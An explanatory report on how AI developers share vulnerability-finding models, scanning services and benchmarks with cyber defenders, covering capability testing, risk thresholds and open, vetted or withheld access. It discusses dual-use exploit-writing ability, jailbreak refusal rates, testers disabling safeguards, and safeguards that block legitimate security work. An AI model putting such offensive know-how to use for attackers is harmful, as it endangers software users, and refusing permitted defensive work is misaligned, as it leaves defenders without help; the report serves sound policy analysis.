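# How AI Developers Release Security Tools and Benchmarks to Defenders

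## What AI developers release to defenders, and the terms involved

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers of the most capable AI models now release resources for people who defend software and networks. These include code that anyone can copy, services such as free scans of a project's source code for security flaws, and access to models that will do security work the ordinary versions refuse. The recipients include company security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, and maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers. Attackers could use much of the same material, so developers have to decide how much to share in each release and with whom.

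### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In an invented example, several browsers and email programs include a small open-source library that opens image files. The library sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a picture's title, then copies the title in without checking its length. A title that is too long will overwrite whatever is next in memory. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. The flaw is also a zero-day until somebody who could fix it learns of it.

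A finder might discover the flaw by reading the code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. The first solid result is usually a proof of concept, in this case a picture that crashes the library on demand. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw, such as a picture that makes the browser run an attacker's instructions. Turning a proof of concept into an exploit can be hard. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave 18 published fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had opened only to selected organisations. Working backwards from the fixes, the model produced proofs of concept for 14 of the flaws and exploits for 8.

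An honest finder reports a vulnerability privately to the software's maintainers. Someone then has to triage the report, which means checking whether the vulnerability is real, new and serious. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder waits a set time before publishing the details, which gives the maintainers time to fix the flaw and a reason not to delay. The industry's standard window has been 90 days. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens it to 30 days for the two most serious grades and 45 days for the rest. Once a patch exists, the company will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details.

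The patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, is in this case one line that checks the title's length. It protects users only after their browser has adopted the new version of the library and they have installed the updated browser. Meanwhile, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was. In the Firefox experiment, the model finished its first exploit in just under an hour, whereas the fixes had taken a median of 19 days to get from Mozilla's public source code to users in a release. Xiao and colleagues tested the JavaScript engine by itself, so these were not complete attacks on a browser. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "patched upstream" as a fix that has been added to the project after a report, so a count of patched flaws doesn't show how many people have installed the fixes.

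### Why finding flaws serves both sides

Up to the proof of concept, someone who looks for flaws in order to report them does the same work as a criminal, and their requests to a model may be identical. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a responsible repair or a break-in. Abilities that are useful for both defence and attack are called dual use. Even writing exploits has a legitimate purpose. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose project maintains a widely used encryption library, as saying that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer", who can confirm the flaw at once.

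Installing a patch closes a hole on the installer's own machine and gives her no way into anyone else's. Some other defensive work also tends to help defenders more than attackers. *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (Rohlf, 2026) describes having the model map which parts of a program are reachable, then remove or restrict whatever a particular installation does not need to expose. The unknown flaws stay in the code but become harder to reach, and nobody has to find them first. An attacker might find the map useful but would gain nothing from the removal.

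Developers can easily release the ability to find security flaws, but attackers can use it as well as defenders. Users are protected only once fixes are installed, which depends on update schedules that no model release changes. Developers also rely on safeguards, meaning the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and the filters that block them. Since defenders and attackers ask for similar things, safeguards strict enough to stop attackers will also stop some defenders. This is a good part of why developers make special releases to defenders.

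### What changes hands

Source code is the most open thing that developers release to defenders. In an open release, a developer publishes a tool, benchmark or model so that anyone can use it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 and required the seven finalist teams to publish their systems as open-source software (DARPA, 2024). Such a system includes a harness, which is the program around a model that gives it tools, instructions, a work environment and checks on its output. Publishing a harness does not publish the model that drives it, so anyone who downloads the code still needs a model. If they rent one from a developer, that company keeps the model itself and can refuse a request or close an account. A user may be able to avoid this control by connecting the same harness to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download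 and run outside its developer's control. The same is true of the harnesses that AI developers now publish themselves.

A defensive benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that measures how well AI finds flaws, repairs them, or detects and investigates attacks. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents one built with the investment firm Paradigm. It contains 117 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The public receives the tasks and test environments, and Yukseloglu's *EVMbench* (2026) explains that each task also comes with an answer key. OpenAI keeps the models it tested. Benchmarks are usually the least risky kind of release, but a good test of exploit-writing can also serve as practice material.

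A developer that offers a free scanning service runs the model itself and gives users only the results. Maintainers who sign up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner get reports that explain a suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, where possible, how to fix it. Anthropic also sells scans to large customers on similar terms. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when a user can steer a model directly, and much lower when the user can receive only a patch or an alert. This seems sound for the risk from steering, but a report on an unrepaired flaw is still sensitive, so it matters who can request a scan of which code.

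Some defenders need to question a model directly. Vetted access gives an ability only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked, as in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Users get a model that refuses fewer requests, while OpenAI keeps the parameters and the right to enforce its rules, which still forbid making malware or testing systems without authorisation. Withholding is stricter and keeps a model or ability from general use, though a few chosen partners may still get access. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving access only to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing. The aim was to give defenders a head start, meaning time with an ability before attackers have an equivalent one.

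With subsidised use, the recipient gets credits or a free subscription, and the developer keeps everything it would keep with a paying customer. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to its February 2026 programme, and Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August. Willison (2026) reports in *Codex for Open Source* that both companies have offered individual maintainers six free months of subscriptions that normally cost $200 a month. The headline sums are list prices for the developer's own product, so they probably overstate what the developer spends. Cash is more flexible. The Atlantic Council points to $12.5 million in grants that the Linux Foundation announced in March 2026, with money from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others, to help maintainers triage and repair reported flaws.

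### How the field reached early 2026

Long before language models, security professionals had a similar argument about whether to publish tools that break into systems. Supporters held that defenders need to attack their own systems to test them, and that criminals would build such tools anyway. Opponents replied that many criminals could not build them, and that publication gave them tools ready-made. Opponents often cite Cobalt Strike, which was made for authorised rehearsals of attacks but which ransomware groups have been repurposing for years, according to Tessl's *Anthropic details how attackers are weaponising Claude Code*. That history shows that criminals will adopt a good tool, but not how many attacks would have failed without it.

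Google's OSS-Fuzz has fuzzed important open-source projects continuously since 2016. The AI Cyber Challenge later tested whether a system could both find and repair flaws without human help. Organisers planted flaws in real C and Java projects and scored what the teams' systems found and fixed. At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. At the final a year later, they found 54 of 63 and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which is arguably better evidence because the flaws in real software are not planted for a contest. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, describes the final as the largest evaluation of autonomous vulnerability analysis to date. The AI developers Anthropic,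 Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final round.

Developers were also testing their own models. In December 2023 Meta published CyberSecEval, an early benchmark that measured how often a model wrote insecure code and how readily it helped with attacks. During 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in hacking competitions designed for people, where it often placed in the top quarter but trailed the best human teams on the hardest problems. In December 2025 the company reported a test on smart contracts that thieves had exploited. On contracts exploited after the models' training data ended, two Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 found vulnerabilities worth a combined $4.6 million. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding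 vulnerabilities, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

The matter gained wider attention on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, writing for the company, reported that the model had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They ran it in a virtual machine with current versions of the projects and ordinary tools, such as debuggers and fuzzers, but gave it no instructions for using the tools and no specialised harness. Some of the projects had already been fuzzed for years. In GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, the model first tried fuzzing and reading the code, without success. It then searched the project's change history, noticed an earlier security fix, and found the same mistake unfixed elsewhere in the code.

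The team looked for memory corruption, the same kind of flaw as the overlong picture title, because a crash makes such flaws comparatively easy to confirm. Claude sorted the crashes and discarded duplicates, and human researchers validated each vulnerability before the team reported it. This makes the figure of 500 more reliable than a count of unchecked candidates. However, it is still a developer's account of its own product on projects it chose. The post doesn't give the number of candidates that failed, so readers can learn what the model can find but little about how often it is wrong. Maintainers had not fixed most of the flaws by then, and the first patches were only beginning to land.

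OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* that OpenAI delayed full access for outside software and reserved the more sensitive uses for vetted professionals. Anthropic, by contrast, put Opus 4.6 on general release with new monitoring inside the model to detect misuse, and warned that blocking suspicious traffic would hinder some legitimate research. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company wanted the tools in defenders' hands "as fast as possible". Within weeks Opus 4.6 had found 22 more vulnerabilities in Firefox, and by October 2026 an unreleased Anthropic model was building multi-step exploits against widely used browsers and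 operating systems.

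## Assessing what a security release would add for attackers and defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic set different limits on security work in February 2026. Before doing so, each had to judge how much a new model would add to what attackers and defenders could already do. A developer usually makes this judgment by testing the model, estimating what others could build with it, comparing it with what is already available, and asking which defenders could use it. The evidence on what models can do is now fairly good, but there is much less on what defenders gain from them.

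Testers first need an idea of what to look for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, techniques, attack stages and likely damage, and then to find the stages where AI would help the attacker most. For example, a gang with plenty of exploits but few skilled people gains little from a model that writes more exploits but could gain a lot from one that runs a break-in unattended.

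### Testing the model

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. Narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as breaking into a web application. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

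Scores depend heavily on the resources a model is given. On narrow tasks, the AI Security Institute provides only a simple harness and 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. This limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do. On the ranges, the institute allows 100 million tokens and expects that recent models would do even better with more. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before. A developer that tests only once, early on, may therefore release a stronger version than the one it tested.

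Testers often switch safeguards off because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. In 2026 the security company Forescout asked models to write two fairly simple exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 wrote both, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused. On the AI Security Institute's narrow tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex ranks alongside Opus 4.6, so its refusals were a poor guide to its ability.

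OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a fuller assessment of GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. Experts then used it to attack a browser and an operating system that were both hardened (built or configured to resist attack). It found unknown flaws in each and turned them into working exploits.

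A developer must also allow for outsiders who will try harder than its own testers did. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers give a model harnesses, extra computing time and other aids, so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with it. This matters most for models with open weights, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards and train it further, and the developer cannot recall it.

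Testing carries risk too, as the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's evaluations and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed.

### Thresholds and what they trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

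OpenAI moved through these levels quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's score on a set of hacking puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could be High, and it first treated a model as High in February 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra. By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra was Critical.

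OpenAI went ahead with Astra's release despite that rating. It delayed parts of the model's development, strengthened monitoring and trained the model to refuse more requests. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then judged the remaining risk acceptable and planned to open the most advanced security work to a small group of testers first.

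Testers can also disagree about the rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment, found that the model could consistently exploit high-impact flaws but had no success against "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's experts, however, had seen it break into a hardened browser. Both findings may be right, since "hardened" covers a wide range of defences, but the rating depends a good deal on how a tester interprets the word.

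Google has a single cyber threshold, "cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google sets an earlier alert level so that it has time to respond. Before Google puts a model over the threshold on general release, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must agree. Google also recommends protecting the model's parameters against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends stricter protection for some other dangerous abilities, but not for this one, because automated defence and changes in people's behaviour could limit the damage from a stolen model.

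Anthropic covers cyber offence in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a California law and which sets out tiers for assessing models. The thresholds in its separate *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is probably the clearest guide to what it does in practice.

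### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what attackers can already cause with available tools. In principle, a developer estimates it by subtracting the expected harm without the release from the expected harm with it. A model can exceed a threshold and still add little risk if attackers already have something as good. Attackers' other options keep improving, so the estimate can change within months.

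Anthropic applies the idea to jailbreaks in a draft framework for rating their severity. IT Brief New Zealand describes the framework's example, Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library that many Java programs use. A model that found the flaw before its disclosure would have given attackers a major advantage, but finding it now gives them none because scanners and existing models can do the same. Under the draft, a jailbreak is severe only if it provides more than what is widely available or materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task takes.

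Google applies the same reasoning to its release decisions. If similarly capable models are already public and have few safeguards, it considers the marginal risk of its own release "likely low". But the baseline for its threshold is a world without generative AI. A Google model could therefore count as dangerous under the threshold and still be acceptable to release because a rival's comparable model is already public.

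Anthropic has also moved in this direction. In its earlier policy, it promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Its 2026 policy separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

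This comparison is reasonable for one release but less so for a long series. If each company compares its model with the one a rival published last month, every step looks small while the total danger grows. A fixed baseline, like the one behind Google's threshold, at least shows the total. The comparison can also mislead if "available" is defined too loosely. If an expert with a good harness could already find a certain kind of flaw in a week, a model that finds it overnight for a beginner still adds a lot, because there are far more beginners than experts.

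### Whether ordinary models can do the same work

If ordinary models in a good harness could find what restricted models find, restricting a model would achieve little. The Dutch security company Hadrian offers some support for this view. It published OpenHack, a free harness that works with many models. The harness maps the parts of a program that an attacker could reach, assigns an AI "expert" to each, and passes every finding to other agents for review and triage. Hadrian says its method found hundreds of issues in open-source applications within hours. Techzine presents this as evidence that such work doesn't need the largest models. But Hadrian is describing its own product, and it did not run a restricted model on the same code.

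Forescout ran a more informative set of tests that varied the help the models received. It first showed eight models two short pieces of code, each with a flaw, and all eight found both. It then gave them the whole codebase of OpenNDS, which runs the log-in pages on many public Wi-Fi networks. Forescout had chosen an old version with known flaws and removed several of the easier ones. It told the models to report only critical flaws that would let an attacker run code remotely, but did not point them to the flawed code.

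Five of the eight models never found a real flaw when given the full codebase. Opus 4.6 found one in three of five runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek v3.2 each did so once. Four of the open-weight models produced false reports in all 20 of their runs, including Kimi K2.5, which had written both exploits when Forescout gave it the vulnerable code. The full codebase was harder in other ways too, but knowing where to look is clearly much of the difficulty in finding flaws.

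Memorized text may also have helped Gemini and DeepSeek. Both found a flaw that Forescout had reported in 2023, so a description of it was already public. Both made the same technical error about it, which Forescout thinks may come from that description. In a single run, Opus 4.6 found the only new flaw in this test, which Forescout's own researchers had missed.

A harness did help, mainly by filtering out false alerts. Forescout ran RAPTOR, an open-source harness, on the latest version of OpenNDS. It raised 72 alerts and dismissed 66 itself. Another agent tested the remaining six on a live copy of the software and dismissed four, which left two real, previously unknown flaws. RAPTOR missed the flaw that Opus 4.6 had found with a plain prompt, because the scanners it relies on cannot follow data between two programming languages. Forescout found a fourth new flaw with its own extended workflow.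 RAPTOR runs on Claude, a strong commercial model, so its results don't show what a harness would add to a free one.

These tests show that ordinary models can find serious new flaws, which weakens the case for restricting every model that can. But they don't establish that ordinary models match restricted ones, because neither company checked whether other models could find the flaws credited to Mythos Preview. A fair comparison would give each model the whole codebase and the same budget, with no hint about the flaw's location or type, since picking out the vulnerable function is much of the work of finding a flaw. It would also include code without the flaw, to measure how often each model raises a false alarm.

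### How fast the ability grows and spreads

The AI Security Institute tracks growth with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, a rate that would increase the horizon nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

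The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of the institute's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them. For most tasks, the institute used experts' estimates of the time needed instead of timing anyone. However, leaving out any one model only moves the 4.7-month figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups have reached similar results with different tasks. Data from the research organisation METR imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software work in general. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison.

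Models now solve nearly all the narrow tasks, so harder ranges give more information. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December 2026 that the two models had solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also notes that the models' safeguards were off, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is strong evidence of ability, but a real company would usually have people or software looking for intruders.

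In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lagged closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It matched each open-weight model with the earlier closed model that performed about as well. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap had "broadly held" by December, while the models anyone could download had become considerably more capable.

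| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Ranges | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Three new ranges | Similar to Claude Mythos 5 | 5 months |

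The lag also depends on how reliably a model must succeed before it counts as having caught up. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, and by May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. In July the open-weight Kimi K3 completed the range once in 10 attempts, as TechInformed reported. Measured by first success, Kimi K3 was about three months behind. Yet in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models.

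Once an open-weight equivalent arrives, attackers may prefer it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. At list prices, a full attempt at a range cost the AI Security Institute about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far. Both the marginal risk of a release and any head start it gives defenders therefore shrink within months.

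### What attack scores leave out

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders need offensive AI to predict which flaws attackers will exploit. They also point out that existing benchmarks cover defence poorly. They found none that tested whether a model could detect flaws across a whole project and trace their root causes, and patching tests covered few types of flaw. A developer can therefore have detailed scores for a model's ability to attack but very few for its ability to defend.

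A model's mistakes can also hurt defenders more than attackers. Zhuo and colleagues describe a criminal who tries thousands of targets and can profit even if nearly every attempt fails. A maintainer who receives the same model's output has to check each report, and a model that is usually wrong may take more of her time than it saves. A cyber range measures how far an attack gets, which is weak evidence of whether the model could spot an intruder in ordinary network traffic or write a patch that breaks nothing else.

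The benefit also depends on the recipient. A browser company has a system for sending out updates and engineers who can confirm a flaw. A small hospital may have neither, and would gain more from a product that a security supplier builds with the model than from the model itself. Differential access means shaping who gets a capability and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. Proposals for it therefore consider a defender's skill and importance as well as the model's power.

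Finally, defenders may not receive the version that produced the score. OpenAI measured Astra's ability to write exploits with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive work, and warned that the safeguards on the released model would sometimes slow or stop legitimate security work. To find out what defenders will gain, a developer has to test the version they will receive, using tasks from their real work.

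## Choosing between open release, vetted access and withholding

Once a developer has a rough idea of how much a model would help attackers and defenders, it has to choose between open release, vetted access and withholding, or combine them.

### The differential access framework

A detailed framework for this choice came out in 2025, with support from the UK AI Security Institute. It is based on the criticism that developers usually decide on access based on how criminals might misuse an ability, without asking whether important defenders could use it. It sets out three approaches, from open to closed.

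Under Promote Access, a developer makes an ability widely available and helps defenders adopt it, for example with early access or subsidies. The framework suggests this for lower-risk abilities, and for models no stronger than what anyone can already download. The drawback is that the developer has little control over what people do with the model.

Under Manage Access, a developer lets some users do more with a model than others. In the framework's sample scheme, makers of operating systems and large security suppliers get a model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security companies and independent researchers can use the model to write a proof of concept but not to plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards. The approach takes a lot of administration, and the checks can delay legitimate defenders.

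Deny by Default limits access to a few defenders and is for the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would give a poorly funded gang the powers of a state. Under the framework, developers should still find some way to help defenders. Otherwise they risk an "offensive overhang", in which defenders stay exposed to anyone who builds or steals a comparable model.

The framework asks a developer to take six steps:

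1. Assess the model's cyber abilities.
2. Set a goal for giving defenders access.
3. Assess possible defenders and select some.
4. Settle on one of the three approaches.
5. Plan the organisational side, such as policies and support for users.
6. Build the technical controls, such as identity checks and monitoring.

The framework's proposed assessment scale runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's overall score is its highest on any kind of task, so a model that scores 2 on one kind and 5 on another counts as a 5. The goal should be narrow enough to limit the candidates. Catching flaws while people are still writing the code narrows them to programmers and the makers of their tools, whereas "reducing security flaws in open-source software" leaves too many.

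Developers then judge defenders on maturity (how secure they are and how well they could use AI) and criticality (how much other people depend on them). "Keystone defenders", such as Apple and Microsoft, score high on both. Many energy and water companies are critical but lack the staff to use a powerful model. Independent researchers are less critical, but the framework gives them second priority because they can find flaws in software that many others use.

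Four example schemes show how the steps might turn out:

| Scheme | Approach | Who uses the model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerator for critical infrastructure | Promote Access | Many start-ups and established security suppliers | Build security products for operators such as energy companies |
| B. Authorisation for security researchers | Manage Access | Many vetted researchers | Do dual-use work, such as writing exploits, to secure open-source software |
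| C. Rapid response force | Manage Access | A smaller group of keystone defenders | Find flaws before software ships and detect intrusions |
| D. Adversarial testing as a service | Deny by Default | The model's operator and very few others | Imitate a state's attack on a defender, then report the weaknesses |

Some releases in 2026 closely resemble these schemes. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber resembles scheme B, and Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, resembles scheme C. The framework's table of keystone defenders names Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco. Anthropic's launch partners included all of them, counting the Linux Foundation as Linux. A free scanning service is a mild version of scheme D.

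The framework uses a model's ability as a stand-in for its risk, because risk is hard to estimate directly. This makes the framework easier to apply but gives developers only limited help with marginal risk. It also offers considerations instead of fixed rules, so two careful developers could follow all six steps and still disagree. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced quite different responses to similar risks, a week apart.

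### The case for open release

Neither company favours unrestricted release of its strongest models, but OpenAI has made many of the arguments for it. OpenAI's April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), warns that "Attackers will not wait" and that criminals can do real harm with mid-range models. It also says advanced cyber abilities will almost certainly spread around the world. If that is right, restrictions will mostly hold back the defenders who obey them. Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls "fall apart" once models are widely available. Restricted models can leak, and other people can build their own.

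Supporters can add that nobody can vet every defender. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws, has more than a million registered users, although most are probably inactive or hobbyists. Everyone who runs a website is a defender too. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on general sale, to check his personal site. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, including settings that would have let other people forge emails from him, and fixed them over the next hour. Many of the problems were probably harmless on their own, but few owners of small sites would have found them, and no access programme is likely to prioritise such people.

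Security researchers have a long tradition of openness. When anyone can inspect a tool, more people can find its flaws, and researchers who don't work for a large organization can contribute.

The main reply is that attackers may have some tools but not this one. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes a comparison that Anthropic ran on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Mozilla had already patched these flaws, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. Publishing Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have given most attackers something they could not get elsewhere.

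Attackers will probably get an equivalent tool eventually, but that doesn't settle whether a developer should give them one now. Zhuo and colleagues doubt access controls but still don't want open release. They would confine offensive agents to audited cyber ranges and pass what those agents learn to defense-only agents.

Brockman's example doesn't really support publishing a model's parameters either, because GPT-5.6 Sol was useful to him while running on OpenAI's computers with safeguards in place. The case for open release is strongest when a model only matches the ones people can already download, and it weakens the further the model exceeds them.

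### The case for vetted access

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, so it puts more weight on verifying users. The company says it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wants to grant access based on objective criteria, such as proof of identity, that it can increasingly apply automatically.

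Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*). Anthropic had just limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

Vetted access also lets a developer restrict or withdraw access after granting it. OpenAI's action plan calls for stricter vetting, monitoring and security commitments as a model becomes more powerful or more permissive. If a user abuses the model, OpenAI can cut the user's quota, demand a new identity check, move the account to a lower tier or close it. It could do none of this if it had published the model's parameters. This seems to be the best argument for vetting, because the developer's first decision about a user doesn't have to be right.

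However, a user who passes an identity check can still misuse the model, and a criminal can steal an honest user's password. Developers try to catch this by monitoring how people use the model, but some defenders have good reasons to object, because their requests may contain clients' data or details of their own security weaknesses. OpenAI warns that its more permissive models may not be fully available under "zero data retention", an arrangement in which it does not keep a customer's requests. A trustworthy company with strict duties of confidentiality might therefore be unable to use these models.

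Vetting can also favour organisations with money and staff. In its action plan, OpenAI accepts that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not operate such models themselves, and proposes to reach them through security suppliers and public programmes. In September 2026, OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. This answers the objection about cost fairly well, but it will do less for a hospital with no staff to spare for training.

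OpenAI's practice has also been narrower than Matin's remark suggests. GPT-5.4-Cyber, the permissive model it announced in April, went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In November OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. It initially limited access to a small number of approved customers because of fears about misuse (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Anthropic had moved the other way in October, when it expanded its verification programme into three tiers, all of which include its most capable models. The two companies now seem to disagree less about whether to vet users than about how many to admit and how soon.

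### The case for withholding

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the fullest argument for withholding a model. Within a few weeks, the model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

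The maintainers had fixed all of these by the time of the announcement, but not many of the others. Anyone who bought access to the model could have looked for the same flaws. Anthropic also expected that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", so it planned for partners to repair the software that everyone else relies on before that happened. It would give the partners up to $100 million in model credits and open-source security organisations $4 million.

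Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to eventually offer models of that class widely. It intended to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model first. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore allowed time to repair the most important software and improve the safeguards before widening access.

A few organisations can protect many people this way, since one fix in Linux or Chrome eventually reaches an enormous number of machines. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The column's writer, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, sought outside opinions partly for that reason. Stamos described an optimistic view, in which defenders can work through a "huge but finite pool of flaws", and a pessimistic one,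 in which every new model will reveal kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined, so a head start with one model will not be enough.

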